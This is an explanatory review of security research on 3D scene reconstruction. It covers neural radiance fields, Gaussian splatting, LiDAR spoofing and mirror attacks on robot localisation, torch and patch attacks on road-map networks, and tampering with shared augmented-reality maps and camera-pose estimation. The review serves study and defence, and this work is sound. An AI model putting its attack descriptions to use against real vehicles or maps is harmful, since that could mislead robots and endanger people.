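# Security of 3D Scene Reconstruction in Robotics, Mapping and Navigation: Explicit Models and Neural Scene Representations

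## How 3D scenes are built and where an attacker can interfere

3D scene reconstruction builds a three-dimensional computer model of a real place from photographs and other sensor readings. A delivery robot uses such a model to steer around a parked van, a map service uses one to show a city from the air, and an augmented-reality headset uses one to keep a virtual arrow fixed to a real street corner. Security researchers study how someone could deliberately make the model wrong, and how that would affect the machine or person relying on it.

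For a long time, most of these models were explicit lists of points, triangles, grid cells or lane lines that an engineer could inspect one at a time. More recently, researchers have also stored scenes implicitly, as a function that a computer must query to learn what lies at a given point. That function is usually held in the weights of a neural network. Security researchers often treat the newer models as a new attack surface. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *IPA-NeRF*, count robotics, urban mapping and autonomous navigation among the uses at stake, and call the security of these models largely unexplored. It is harder to settle whether implicit storage itself is the source of the risk, because the newer systems also changed how colour depends on viewpoint, how software fits the model to photographs, and whether a network trained on other places helps with the reconstruction.

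### From a street to a stored scene

In the capture stage, for example, a survey car drives down a street and takes three hundred photographs, perhaps with laser distance readings. The street has a blue van at the kerb, a stop sign some metres beyond it and a shop window opposite.

Software then works out where the camera stood for each shot. Structure from motion (SfM) does this by matching features across images. The corner of the shop window, for example, appears in dozens of photographs. Each appearance fixes a line of sight from one camera, and if the camera positions are right, all those lines meet at one point in space. A step called bundle adjustment refines the estimated cameras and points together until the points project close to the matched features in the photographs. The result is a position and orientation for every photograph (its pose) and a sparse point cloud, the 3D coordinates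 of the matched features. A robot in an unfamiliar place has to do something similar as it moves, building a map while estimating its own position in it. This is called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

In the next step, fitting, software adjusts a full model of the street until it matches the photographs. The model is then saved as a file, which may be sent to a fleet or published. A robot might use it to plan a path past the van, a map service to draw the street for a tourist, a driving company to replay the junction in simulation, or a headset to locate itself by comparing its camera view with the stored scene.

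Errors in one stage can carry over to later stages. *From Fields to Splats* (Ahmad, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 140 papers, lists a strong dependence on accurate camera poses among the weaknesses of neural radiance fields. A mistake in the second stage can therefore ruin a model even when the photographs and fitting code are sound.

### Explicit models

The point cloud is the simplest explicit model, a list of 3D positions, sometimes with colours. Laser scanners produce point clouds directly. A mesh joins points into triangles to give the van a surface. Mapping firms usually overlay photographs on that surface. An occupancy grid divides space into cells and records how likely each is to be filled by something solid, which suits collision avoidance. A high-definition road map holds the coordinates of lane lines, kerbs, stop lines, signs and traffic lights, in far more detail than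 a phone's navigation app needs.

An inspector who suspects that a road map shows a kerb that does not exist can look it up and delete it. This advantage is smaller for a cloud of ten million unlabelled points, because only another program can find the anomalous ones.

### Neural radiance fields

A neural radiance field (NeRF) has no list to look through. Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *NeRF*, trained one network per scene to compute the mapping

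F: (x, d) → (c, σ)

where x is a position in space, d a viewing direction, c a colour and σ (sigma) a density, which acts roughly as opacity per unit of distance. The position goes through eight layers of 256 units, which yield the density. Only after that does the viewing direction enter, in one further layer that leads to the colour. Density therefore depends on position alone: the van takes up the same space from wherever one looks, while its colour may vary.

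The van's shape is spread across the network's weights, with no separate entry in the file, and changing a weight changes the function in many places at once. This makes the representation awkward for both inspectors and attackers. Jiang's team remark that storing the scene in weights makes it hard to manipulate the output directly without spoiling the rest of the reconstruction.

To draw one pixel, software sends a ray from the camera into the scene, queries the network at sample points along it, and adds up the answers:

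C = Σᵢ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ

αᵢ = 1 − exp(−σᵢ δᵢ)

Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁), with T₁ = 1

In this compositing sum, δᵢ is the spacing between neighbouring samples, αᵢ is the opacity of sample i, and the transmittance Tᵢ is the fraction of the ray that gets past everything nearer the camera.

Suppose a ray has just two samples, one on a blue van and one on the red stop sign behind it. Both have a density of 30 per metre and a spacing of 0.1 metres, so σδ = 3 and each has an opacity of 1 − e⁻³, about 0.950. Nothing is in front of the van, so its weight in the pixel is 1 × 0.950 = 0.950. Only about 0.050 of the ray reaches the sign, so the sign's weight is 0.050 × 0.950, about 0.047. The pixel is therefore blue with a trace of red, although the two samples are equally opaque.

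If an attacker lowers the density at the van to 1 per metre and leaves the sign unchanged, the van's opacity drops to 0.095, the sign's weight rises to 0.860, and the pixel turns red. This single edit near the camera removes the van from view and exposes the sign. Conversely, a small opaque patch close to the lens can hide everything behind it.

Different scenes can also produce the same sum. A blue haze half a metre from the camera can produce the same pixel as a blue van ten metres away, and only photographs from other positions can rule out the haze. A reconstruction can therefore look right from the places where the survey car stopped and still have matter in the wrong place. This is a serious problem for a robot, though it matters little to someone who only views the scene.

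Fitting a NeRF means adjusting its weights until rendered pixels match photographed ones. Mildenhall and colleagues rendered random batches of rays and used gradient descent to reduce the total squared difference between rendered and photographed colours, Σ ‖Ĉ(r) − C(r)‖². The fitting needs the photographs, their camera poses and the bounds of the scene; for real scenes, the team got the poses from COLMAP, a structure-from-motion package. A loss that compares only colours is called a photometric loss. It doesn't test whether the photographs have been altered, so if someone has painted a stop sign out of them, a NeRF that fits them well will also lack the stop sign.

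View-dependent colour, which changes with the direction from which a point is seen, lets a model represent surfaces like the shop window. Mildenhall's team found that a model without it could not recreate the reflection on the tread of a toy bulldozer. It also lets the model fit inconsistent photographs. A photograph that disagrees with all the others can be stored as an odd colour visible from only one direction, whereas an opaque wall of fixed colour would force some compromise between them. An attacker who wants a false picture to appear from a single viewpoint, as in illusory poisoning of NeRF, may be able to use this flexibility, density close to the camera, or both.

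### Gaussian splatting

Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, did away with the network. Their scene is a long list of coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids, or splats, between one and five million of them in the scenes they tested. Each splat has a centre, three lengths, a rotation, an opacity and a set of colour numbers. The lengths and the rotation together give the covariance matrix that describes the ellipsoid,

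Σ = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ

with S holding the lengths and R the rotation. The team stored the two separately because gradient descent, applied to the matrix itself, easily produces one that describes no possible ellipsoid.

For each image, the renderer projects the ellipsoids onto the picture as soft-edged blots, sorts them by depth and blends them front to back. It uses the same compositing sum as NeRF, except that αᵢ is the splat's opacity multiplied by a factor that falls from 1 at the blot's centre towards 0 at its edge. The van-and-sign arithmetic therefore still applies, and an attacker can still hide a scene behind something small and near the camera.

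View-dependent colour carries over to splats as well. Each splat stores coefficients for spherical harmonics, a fixed family of smooth patterns over the sphere of directions, and the renderer mixes the patterns to get the colour for a given viewpoint. With the four bands that Kerbl and colleagues used, these coefficients make up 48 of the 59 numbers in a splat, so most of the file describes how colour varies with direction. This directional detail brought a measurable but modest benefit. The team also found that when a capture leaves out some angles, the fitting can give a splat a completely wrong base colour. To work around this, they fitted the base colour first and added one band of directional detail every 1,000 steps. A car that drives down one lane photographs most surfaces from a narrow range of angles, so street captures seem likely to run into this problem even without an attacker.

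The loss is again photometric. It weights the average absolute colour difference at 80 per cent and the structural dissimilarity between small patches at 20 per cent.

Adaptive density control, the step that adds splats where error persists and removes nearly transparent ones, has no counterpart in the original NeRF. Fitting starts with one splat for each point in the sparse cloud from structure from motion. After a warm-up, the software checks every 100 steps how strongly the loss is pulling each splat across the image. A strong pull, above a threshold of 0.0002 in Kerbl and colleagues' tests, usually marks an area that the model does not yet reproduce well. If the splat there is small, the software clones it and moves the copy in the direction of the pull. If it is large, the software replaces it with two splats, each scaled down by a factor of 1.6. The software also deletes splats whose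 opacity has fallen below a minimum and periodically removes any that have become very large. Every 3,000 steps, it sets all opacities close to zero so that only the splats needed to reproduce the photographs become opaque again.

These rules can change the number of splats in a scene by orders of magnitude. On small synthetic scenes, the team began with 100,000 randomly placed splats. The software quickly pruned them to between 6,000 and 10,000, and the finished models held 200,000 to 500,000. A NeRF has the same number of weights whether it depicts a blank wall or a hedge, but the memory a splat model takes up depends on the content of the photographs, so anyone who controls the photographs has some control over memory use.

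Gaussian splats are explicit elements with learned parameters. One can open the file, count the splats, and move or delete any of them, and no stage requires a neural network. "Neural" means that a network is involved, while "implicit" means that one has to query a function to find out what is where. A NeRF is both, and a plain splat scene is neither. Some surveys, such as that of Ahmad and colleagues, blur this distinction by filing splatting under "neural scene representations", though they correctly call it explicit. Inspecting a single splat reveals very little, however, because the van may consist of thousands of overlapping ellipsoids with no label tying them together.

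### Pretrained reconstruction networks

NeRF and splatting, as described so far, start from scratch for every scene. A pretrained reconstruction network is instead trained once on many scenes, and can then build a new one from a few images in a single pass. Papers call such networks generalizable or feed-forward. *Reconstructing 4D Spatial Intelligence* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) traces how they replaced separate programs for feature matching, structure from motion, bundle adjustment and dense depth estimation. DUSt3R estimates depth, camera pose and a dense map of points together. VGGT, a later network, produces such outputs within seconds. Others, such as Splatt3R, produce a set of splats directly from two photographs.

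Some pipelines use a neural network to produce an explicit scene. The robot may receive an ordinary point cloud, but its contents depend on weights that someone else trained on data the robot's owner has probably never seen. Each step in the older pipeline had a geometric check that an engineer could inspect, such as the distance between a projected point and its matched image feature. A single forward pass leaves fewer intermediate results to check, though many of these networks also output uncertainty estimates.

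| Model | What the file holds | Storage | Neural network involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point cloud, mesh, occupancy grid, road map | Points, triangles, cells, lane lines | Explicit | Not necessarily |
| NeRF | Network weights | Implicit | Yes, it is the scene |
| Gaussian splatting | Ellipsoids with fitted parameters | Explicit | No |
| Output of a pretrained network | Often points or splats | Usually explicit | Yes, it builds the scene |

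### How researchers score a scene

Most papers on the subject report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. To compute it, one renders the scene from a viewpoint for which a reference photograph exists, takes the mean squared difference between the two images (MSE), and converts it to decibels. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE)

A typical error of 0.1 per pixel gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.01 gives 40, so a higher number means a closer match. In Kerbl and colleagues' tests on one standard set of real scenes, splatting averaged 27.21 decibels after about 42 minutes of fitting, while the best NeRF variant of the time averaged 27.69 after 48 hours. The splat scenes rendered at 134 frames a second, compared with 0.06 for the NeRF, but they took up 734 megabytes, compared with 8.6.

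PSNR has a serious weakness as a security measure because it averages error over the whole image. Suppose a stop sign fills 40 by 40 pixels of a 1,600 by 1,000 photograph, a thousandth of its area, and an attack makes each of those pixels wrong by 0.5. An otherwise perfect rendering would still have a PSNR of 36 decibels, and one that scored 27.2 before the attack would fall to about 26.7. Losing a stop sign can thus lower PSNR by less than the ordinary differences between methods. The meaning of a score also depends on the attacker's aim. A low PSNR marks success when the aim is to wreck a scene, but when the aim is to plant a chosen picture, success is a high PSNR measured against that picture.

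Papers on detection often use AUROC instead, which is the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned scene higher than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. Neither number measures whether a robot would crash. Measuring that requires a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next, so errors can lead to a collision or a wrong route.

### Where neural and splat scenes are in use

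Mapping firms have adopted splats mainly for people to look at. Vargas (2026) of Esri, a large maker of mapping software, wrote in August in *Meshes vs. Gaussian Splats* that textured meshes had been the standard product for years, but splats were increasingly popular for visualisation, public communication and cultural heritage. Splats keep power lines visible and make vegetation look fuller. In September the Chinese map service Amap launched ABot-Earth 0.7, a model that turns a satellite image or a text description into a kilometre-scale city scene in splat format, in about ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. According to 凤凰网's *从星球到街景一键生成！高德新世界模型来了，消费级显卡可跑* (2026), a trade-press report, Amap uses the model in its aerial street view and its live navigation service. The model has to invent details that a satellite image does not show, such as shop fronts.

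Apple (2026) announced in June that the Flyover view in its maps would combine aerial imagery with AI. *Apple Map's Flyover feature is getting a giant upgrade* (Davies, 2026) reported that users suspected Gaussian splatting, but Apple did not name the technique.

The best-documented use of splats in driving is simulation. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company, described them in February as a purely reconstructive way of simulating drives that breaks down visually when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one. Waymo made this assessment while arguing for its own competing learned simulator, but the limitation is what one would expect of a model built only from photographs taken in one lane.

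A false scene could cause physical harm when a robot relies on it, but the public record on robots is thinner. Fang (2024), in *Embodied Spatial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on scene models for robots, scaled implicit scenes up to buildings and city blocks by aligning and blending several of them. Ahmad and colleagues found splats in research systems for SLAM and for robot arms. Łysoń (2026), in *Przełom na MIT*, reported the arrival of Gleanmer, a chip from MIT, in June 2026. According to Nandi (2026), in *New 6 mW Chip Helps Small Robots Build 3D Maps in Real Time*, the chip draws six milliwatts and builds 3D maps in real time for small robots. Its maps are Gaussian-based, a broader family than photorealistic splatting. Niantic Spatial's *Ground Truth* advertises both 3D reconstruction of large areas and camera-based positioning for machines. These sources show that the parts for a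 robot fleet that steers by splats or NeRFs are on sale or in development, but not that such a fleet exists today.

### Kinds of attack and points of access

Three terms recur in the experiments. Poisoning means altering the data or process used to produce a scene or model. A test-time perturbation is a small change to the images a trained network receives, chosen to make its output wrong without altering the network. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger, such as a particular viewpoint or image pattern. The terms can overlap. Jiang and colleagues distinguish backdoors planted by poisoning the training data from those made by directly changing a model's parameters or structure.

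A NeRF fitted to a single street takes coordinates and viewing directions as input, so an attacker has no input image to perturb after fitting. Pretrained networks take images as input, and every step from the pixels to the reconstructed scene is differentiable. An attacker can therefore use gradients to find which small pixel changes do the most damage. This vulnerability comes from pretraining and would remain even if the network output the scene as a point cloud.

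The perturbation budget, written ε, caps how far an attacker may change any pixel. Its meaning depends on the pixel scale. A budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is about 3 per cent of the range, which is hard for a person to notice, but on a scale of 0 to 1 it would exceed the whole range. White-box attacks use the target system's internals, such as its weights, and black-box attacks do not.

An attacker can reach the street scene at seven points.

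| Point of access | What changes | What the attacker needs | Models exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical scene | Objects, signs, surfaces | Presence in the street | All |
| Sensor | Light or signals reaching a camera or laser scanner | Proximity to the vehicle | All |
| Images | Stored or uploaded photographs | A contributor account or access to storage | All models built from images |
| Initial point cloud | Starting points for fitting | Access between positioning and fitting | Mainly splats |
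| Training code | The loss, the data loading, the density rules | A place in the software supply chain | NeRF, splats, pretrained networks |
| Finished scene file | Elements or weights | Access to storage or delivery | All |
| Shared network weights | A published pretrained model | A download that others trust | Pretrained networks |

The first three rows apply to a mesh much as they do to a NeRF. For example, a misleading poster on the shop front appears in the photographs regardless of which software processes them.

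The initial point cloud can strongly affect the quality of the reconstruction. When Kerbl and colleagues replaced it with random points on three real scenes, average PSNR fell from 26.05 to 20.42 decibels, about eight times the loss from removing view-dependent colour. Random points did little harm on synthetic scenes with full camera coverage. The experiment did not test a deliberate attack, but it shows that fitting does not reliably recover from a poor initial point cloud. The basic NeRF takes only the camera poses from this stage, so tampering with the points alone would not affect it.

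The effect of implicit storage is clearest when an attacker edits the finished scene file. Removing the stop sign from a road map takes one deletion. In a splat scene, the attacker must first find the few thousand ellipsoids that make up the sign. In a NeRF, they must refit the weights so that the sign disappears but the van, the kerb and the shop window stay the same. The removal is also hard for someone checking the file to detect, because the weights have no identifiable gap where the sign used to be.

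Tampering with shared weights can affect more scenes than an attack at any of the other six points. A poisoned photograph damages the reconstruction of one street, while a tampered reconstruction network can affect every scene that people build with it after downloading it, including streets the attacker has never visited.

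## Attacks on point clouds, road maps and shared augmented-reality maps

An attacker can mislead a machine that relies on an explicit model without changing the stored file. For example, many self-driving vehicles estimate their position by comparing laser readings with a point cloud, and false readings can shift that estimate by several metres.

### How a laser scan finds its place in a point cloud

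A LiDAR, or laser scanner, times the reflections of its own pulses and turns each one into a 3D point. It typically delivers ten to twenty scans a second. Scan-matching software then searches for the position and heading at which the new points lie on top of the stored ones. In its basic form, it pairs each new point pᵢ with the nearest stored point qᵢ and chooses the rotation R and shift t that minimise

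E(R, t) = Σᵢ ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

It pairs the points again from the new position and repeats until the position estimate stops changing. It discards pairs further apart than a cut-off (a metre, for instance), so a van that has driven away since the mapping run does not skew the estimate.

Points on real and false walls count equally in the sum. Suppose a robot is standing still and 100 of its points fix its position along the street, all fitting best at a shift s of zero. An attacker adds 50 points that fit best at a shift of 0.5 metres. The software now minimises 100s² + 50(s − 0.5)², which gives s = 25/150, or about 0.17 metres. A system that adds up its movements from scan to scan, at ten scans a second, could be 1.7 metres out after one second. If only 10 genuine points fixed the robot's position, the error from a single scan would be 0.42 metres.

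The number of points that help fix the robot's position depends on the shape of the place. A long plain wall fixes the robot's distance from the wall, but the scan can slide along it with hardly any change in the sum. Corners and doorways prevent this sliding. In an open square with one building at its edge, most of the points that fix the position may lie in a single direction, and an attacker who can falsify the points in that direction has a good chance of shifting the position estimate.

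### False laser returns

*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) converts this geometry into a score. The attack uses a spoofer, a roadside device that fires laser pulses at the passing scanner. It can insert false points, or remove real ones by swamping their reflections, across about 80 degrees of the horizontal view.

The score starts from how steeply E rises when the estimated position moves in each possible direction. The direction with the gentlest rise, v, is the one in which the scan holds the robot least firmly. Each point i also has a direction uᵢ that it constrains most strongly, and its importance is

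Iᵢ = |v · uᵢ|

Points with a value near 1 help prevent the scan from sliding. The team divided the horizon into 72 sectors of five degrees and added up the importance of the points in each. They multiplied each sector's total by 8 − d, where d is its distance, in sectors, from the most important sector. Points within reach of a single spoofer raise the overall score, and points elsewhere lower it.

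In simulations with 16 spoofer placements, the dangerous places were those with scores above −1,000. False points shifted the position estimates of A-LOAM, one of three positioning programs tested, by 4.1 metres on average in that band and by less than 0.4 metres everywhere else. The threshold was less clear for KISS-ICP, which was off by 7.7 metres in the band just below −1,000. A bus operator could compute the same score along a route, and Nagata and colleagues suggest adding other sensors where it is high.

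They then tested a ground vehicle with a 32-beam scanner and capped the scanner's range at 50 metres so that the score would vary along the course.

| Program | What it aligns each scan with | Error when points disappear | Error when false points appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | A local map built on the way | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | A local map built on the way | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | A map stored beforehand | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

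The paper's headline error of more than 4.2 metres on all three algorithms applies only to removing points. Injecting points was the stronger attack in simulation, but the real device could falsify only 8 to 10 of the scanner's 32 layers. The team cites an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres puts a car on the lane line of a local road, and even the smallest error was far above that. Errors were smallest with the stored map, but the three algorithms differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the map.

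The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the route and the scanner model. The vehicle had no motion sensors or satellite positioning, and the course included open ground. A follow-up paper, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), targeted places with many walls and corners. It replaced the usual curved screen of false points with a flat wall or a corner, so that the points pull the estimate in a consistent direction. The attack also moved this false shape towards or away from the scanner. A wall that jumps too far between scans exceeds the pairing cut-off, and in simulation the error was largest just below that limit.

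The team counted an attack as successful if it caused an error of at least 3 metres. Across 100 simulated spoofer locations on each of three courses, the success rate rose from 22.8 per cent with a static screen to 87.2 per cent. An indoor test with a real spoofer reached nearly 100 per cent on all three programs, but that figure comes from running the software 100 times on each recording, so it is little evidence of how often a fresh attempt would work. The more important result is that the attack worked on FAST-LIO2 and GLIM, which combine LiDAR with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. The earlier paper had suggested this kind of combination as a protection.

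The defence that Nagata and colleagues propose, ISD-SLAM, keeps the motion readings separate and compares them with the LiDAR estimate. It computes

D = w₁ E_orientation + w₂ E_speed

where the two errors measure disagreement about heading and speed, and w₁ and w₂ are weights chosen in advance. When D passes a threshold, the system discards the LiDAR estimate and navigates by dead reckoning, which means adding up its measured movements from the last trusted position. It restarts LiDAR positioning after the attack.

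The detector's alarms were correct 96 per cent of the time (precision 0.96), and it caught 97 per cent of the errors it should have caught (recall 0.97). It also limited the sudden drift in FAST-LIO2. All these results come from simulation, and the team concedes that the weights are hard to set when the route is not known in advance. Dead reckoning accumulates error, so it can bridge an interruption but probably not a long attack.

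Newer scanners mark their pulses and reject any that lack the mark, which blocks most injected signals. *MirrorDrift* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) gets around this defence with a swinging mirror that reflects the scanner's own pulses, so the scanner records objects where there are none. On an electric wheelchair carrying a scanner with marked pulses, the mirror caused errors of 3.5 to 6.0 metres in KISS-ICP, FAST-LIO2 and GLIM. Simulations showed that these errors came mainly from the false points, because hiding the scenery behind the mirror caused errors of at most 0.24 metres. The attack has a short range, and careful placement of the mirror helped little beyond about 3 metres from the route.

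### Road maps drawn while driving

High-definition road maps take a lot of labour to survey and correct, so some driving systems now draw their own maps as the car moves. A neural network converts images from cameras around the car into lines, seen from above, that mark road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. The resulting map is as explicit as a surveyed one, but its accuracy depends on what the network learned.

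Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that online map construction networks tend to draw roads as symmetrical, even at forks, merges and car park entrances, where one edge bends away while the other runs straight on. With no attacker present, MapTR, a widely used network, drew about a third of 100 such scenes as symmetrical. VectorMapNet, an older network, did so in 60 of them.

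The team traces the bias to three causes. Only about a quarter of the training scenes were asymmetric. The networks also use neighbouring lines to estimate each line, which helps when a lorry hides a kerb but gives the wrong shape when the hidden kerb turns off and the opposite one runs straight. Finally, each line consists of freely movable points, typically 20, with no constraint that preserves curvature. The network's uncertainty estimate gave little warning of these errors, since it was lower for the false symmetrical predictions (0.178) than for asymmetric ones (0.464).

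An attacker can exploit this from the roadside with a bright torch whose glare covers the start of the turn, or with a printed patch. Positioning the torch required only queries to the network, but designing the patch required access to its internals. The attack has two versions. Road straightening removes a turn from the map, and the early-turn attack moves the turn closer to the car.

Lou and colleagues gave the false maps to a standard path planner to measure the consequences. Road straightening raised the share of scenes with at least one unreachable destination from 27 to 44 per cent, with either the torch or the patch. The early-turn attack raised the share of scenes in which a planned path crossed a real road edge from 10 to 27 per cent with the torch, and to 21 per cent with the patch. Yet in the early-turn test, the torch lowered the usual map-accuracy score only from 47.1 to 44.4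 per cent. The score averages over all the lines on a map, so one dangerously misplaced kerb may barely change it, just as a missing stop sign may barely change PSNR.

The team also drove a test car past eight real sites. With the torch, the network predicted a straight road at all eight, though it had already got one of them wrong without interference. The patch had the same effect at seven. The torch produced early turns at only three sites, and the patch at two. These tests examined only the map that the network produced from camera images, so they do not show a car taking a wrong turn.

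Extra training on asymmetric roads cut the unreachable share under the torch attack from 44 to 33 per cent. Under the patch attack, it cut the share only to 41 per cent, and the rate of unsafe paths rose by one percentage point. Adding LiDAR also removed some of the harm. For GeMap, another mapping network, the unreachable share under the torch attack was 36 per cent with cameras alone and 27 per cent with cameras and LiDAR, compared with 15 per cent for the combined system without an attack.

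*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends the attack by using up to two near-infrared sources, which people barely notice. A single light often fails because another visible kerb still reveals the turn. The new attack raised the unreachable share to between 51 and 55 per cent on three networks, and paths crossed a road edge in 30 to 33 per cent of scenes. The test cameras had no infrared filter, and a camera with one should be harder to disturb.

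Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, used an image generator trained on driving scenes, rather than lights or patches, to find believable shadows and wet surfaces that make MapTR fail without changing the road layout. Their method suppressed 57.7 per cent of road-edge detections and could also make the network draw edges that do not exist. Filters that remove the fine noise of ordinary image attacks were of limited use. Median filtering restored 80.7 per cent of the detections lost to such noise, but only 35.7 per cent of those lost to the generated shadows and wet surfaces.

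This search needed full access to the mapping network, but Wang and colleagues also found similar failures in unaltered driving footage, so the weakness can cause errors without an attacker. A rough chalk copy of the generated patterns on a closed road also shifted the predictions in the intended direction.

### Shared augmented-reality maps

Several people can see the same virtual object on the same real desk only if their devices share a map. In a typical service, the map is a cloud-hosted list of 3D feature points with virtual objects attached to it. A phone locates itself by matching features in its camera images against the list, and this step has its own weaknesses. To read from the map, a user sends camera images, motion readings and sometimes GPS coordinates, and receives the nearby virtual objects. To write to the map, the user sends similar data together with a new object.

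In *That Doesn't Go There*, Slocum, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked three such services with the permissions of an ordinary user. Google's Cloud Anchors lets app users build shared maps of a room or a garden. Google's Geospatial API covers places in Street View, and only trusted collectors supply its map. Meta's Mapillary builds a worldwide map from photographs that the public uploads.

For Cloud Anchors, the team pointed a phone at a picture of the place on a computer monitor. This let them read objects in 76 of 96 attempts across six places, and in 56 of 96 when the picture contained clutter that the real place had lacked. Writing an object into a place the attacker had not entered also worked in 56 of 96 attempts. Results varied considerably with the scenery. Writing succeeded in all 16 attempts at an outdoor barbecue but in only one of 16 in a garden, where legitimate users also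 had trouble. On the Geospatial API, the team used a picture and a false GPS position to read objects at 23 campus locations, with a 100 per cent success rate at the best distance from the monitor.

Anyone could upload photos to Mapillary, so an attacker could change the map itself. Slocum and colleagues swapped the GPS coordinates of photo sequences taken in different places, and the service accepted all 15 sequences. In a reconstruction of what a user would see, a sign saying it was safe to dig appeared beside an underground gas line. The team also edited a stop sign into photos of a street that had none, and Mapillary's object detector added the sign to the map. They ran these tests in an isolated part of the service with Mapillary's permission. Mapillary had no public augmented-reality viewer at the time, so the team built its own to show the effect on users.

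The researchers disclosed the attacks to Google and Meta, and the success rates are for the services as they stood in 2023. Later work has turned to groups that cooperate through headsets. *Just stop doing everything for now!* (2025) examines security attacks in remote collaborative mixed reality. *CAESAR* (2026) describes a simulated search-and-rescue exercise in which the headsets align their coordinates through shared anchors. The exercise is designed for studying the effects of attacks that put team members out of sync or manipulate what they see together.

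### What an explicit element can be checked against

The ability to look up and delete a single element helps only if someone can tell that the element is false. That requires a second source that the attacker has not also falsified, such as a new photograph of the spot where Mapillary shows the stop sign. False data can't be recognized from its format, because a false kerb is stored as an ordinary line and a mirror image as ordinary points.

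How a system uses the second source also matters. FAST-LIO2 and GLIM merge motion readings with laser points into a single estimate, and false points still moved that estimate by metres. ISD-SLAM compares the two sources and drops the laser estimate when they disagree, which worked better, at least in simulation. For shared maps, Slocum and colleagues tried a depth camera, which shows a monitor as a flat surface whatever picture it displays. A network trained on 12 scenes and tested on three others caught about 80 per cent of the cases it was meant to flag, with a precision of 84 per cent. Many phones have no depth sensor, so the check would not protect a service open to all phones.

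A false element may also do no harm. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) stress that an error becomes dangerous only if it survives sensor fusion and the later planning and control stages. The vehicle experiments described here measured errors in positions and maps, not collisions, but they show that an attacker can already hide a turn, add a fake stop sign or shift a robot's estimated position by several metres when the scene is stored as a plain list of points and lines.

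## Attacks on camera positioning, the step that explicit and neural models share

A mesh, a NeRF and a splat scene built from the same photographs usually start from the same estimate of the camera positions, which structure from motion (SfM) produces. An attacker who can disturb this estimate therefore doesn't need to know which kind of model will use it.

### How software works out where a camera stood

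COLMAP, the SfM package used in most of the experiments below, adds photographs to a growing model one at a time. *Structure-from-Motion Revisited* (Schönberger and Frahm, 2016) describes the procedure.

The software first finds keypoints, small spots it should recognise from another angle, such as the corner of the shop window. For each keypoint, it computes a descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises what the spot looks like. SIFT, COLMAP's default method, uses 128 numbers that record how brightness changes around the spot and in which directions.

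Matching pairs each keypoint in one photograph with the most similar one in another. A common safeguard, the ratio test, drops a match if the second-best candidate is almost as similar, which often happens with a row of identical windows.

Two spots can look alike without being the same spot, so the software also checks the geometry. Seen from the second camera, a keypoint's line of sight crosses the picture as a straight line, and the true match must lie on it. This is the epipolar constraint:

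x′ᵀ E x = 0, with E = [t]ₓ R

Here x and x′ are the positions of the matched keypoints in the two images, R is the rotation between the cameras, t is the direction of movement, and [t]ₓ is the matrix that computes the cross product with t. If a side-facing camera on the survey car moves along the street without turning, the equation reduces to y′ = y, so the window corner must appear at the same height in both photographs.

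The software estimates R and t from each of many small random samples of matches and keeps the estimate that fits the most matches, a method called RANSAC. It then discards the matches that don't fit. If too few remain, it does not link the two photographs.

Triangulation turns the surviving matches into 3D points by finding where their lines of sight meet. For the side-facing camera, the distance to a point is

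Z = f b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance the camera moved and d is how far the point shifted in the picture. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a movement of 1 metre, a van 10 metres away shifts by 100 pixels. If a false match gives a shift of 80 pixels, the van ends up 12.5 metres away. The epipolar check cannot catch this error, because the false match still lies on the correct line.

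The software registers each further photograph by computing its pose from points already in the model, and then triangulates new points from it. Bundle adjustment refines all the poses P and points X together by minimising

Σ ρ(‖π(P, X) − x‖²)

where π(P, X) is the place in the image where a point ought to appear, x is the place where the software found it, and ρ limits the influence of large errors. The distance between the two places is the reprojection error.

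Registering a photograph requires existing points, and adding points requires registered photographs, so errors can compound. Schönberger and Frahm warn that one badly chosen photograph can lead to a series of wrong poses and points, and that a model may never recover from a bad first pair of photographs.

### How the errors spread

Multi-view stereo, the classical way to build a dense point cloud or mesh from photographs, takes its poses and sparse points from SfM, as COLMAP's documentation explains. Gaussian splatting uses the same two inputs, while a NeRF needs only the poses.

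A wrong pose therefore makes all three combine colours that belong to different places. If the software turns a camera by one degree too much, its line of sight to a van 10 metres away is off by about 17 centimetres. A photograph that the software fails to register contributes nothing to the model, so part of the street may be missing.

### Breaking the matches between photographs

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *PoInit-of-View*, altered photographs so that the same spot no longer looks the same from two positions. Their attack maximises a cross-view inconsistency loss,

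L = ‖G(R) − G(A)‖₁

where R is an untouched reference photograph, A is one that the attacker alters, and G measures how brightness changes from each pixel to its neighbours. SIFT builds its descriptors from these changes, so a larger L should push the descriptors of a matching pair apart. A cap keeps every pixel within 16 of its original value on a scale of 0 to 255, and two further terms discourage conspicuous changes.

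COLMAP provides no gradients to guide such an attack, so the team computed the alterations on its own splat model and then ran an unmodified COLMAP on the altered photographs. The attacker needs no access to the victim's software but must alter 60 per cent of the photographs. Someone who publishes a complete set of images can do that, but one contributor among many to a shared map usually can't.

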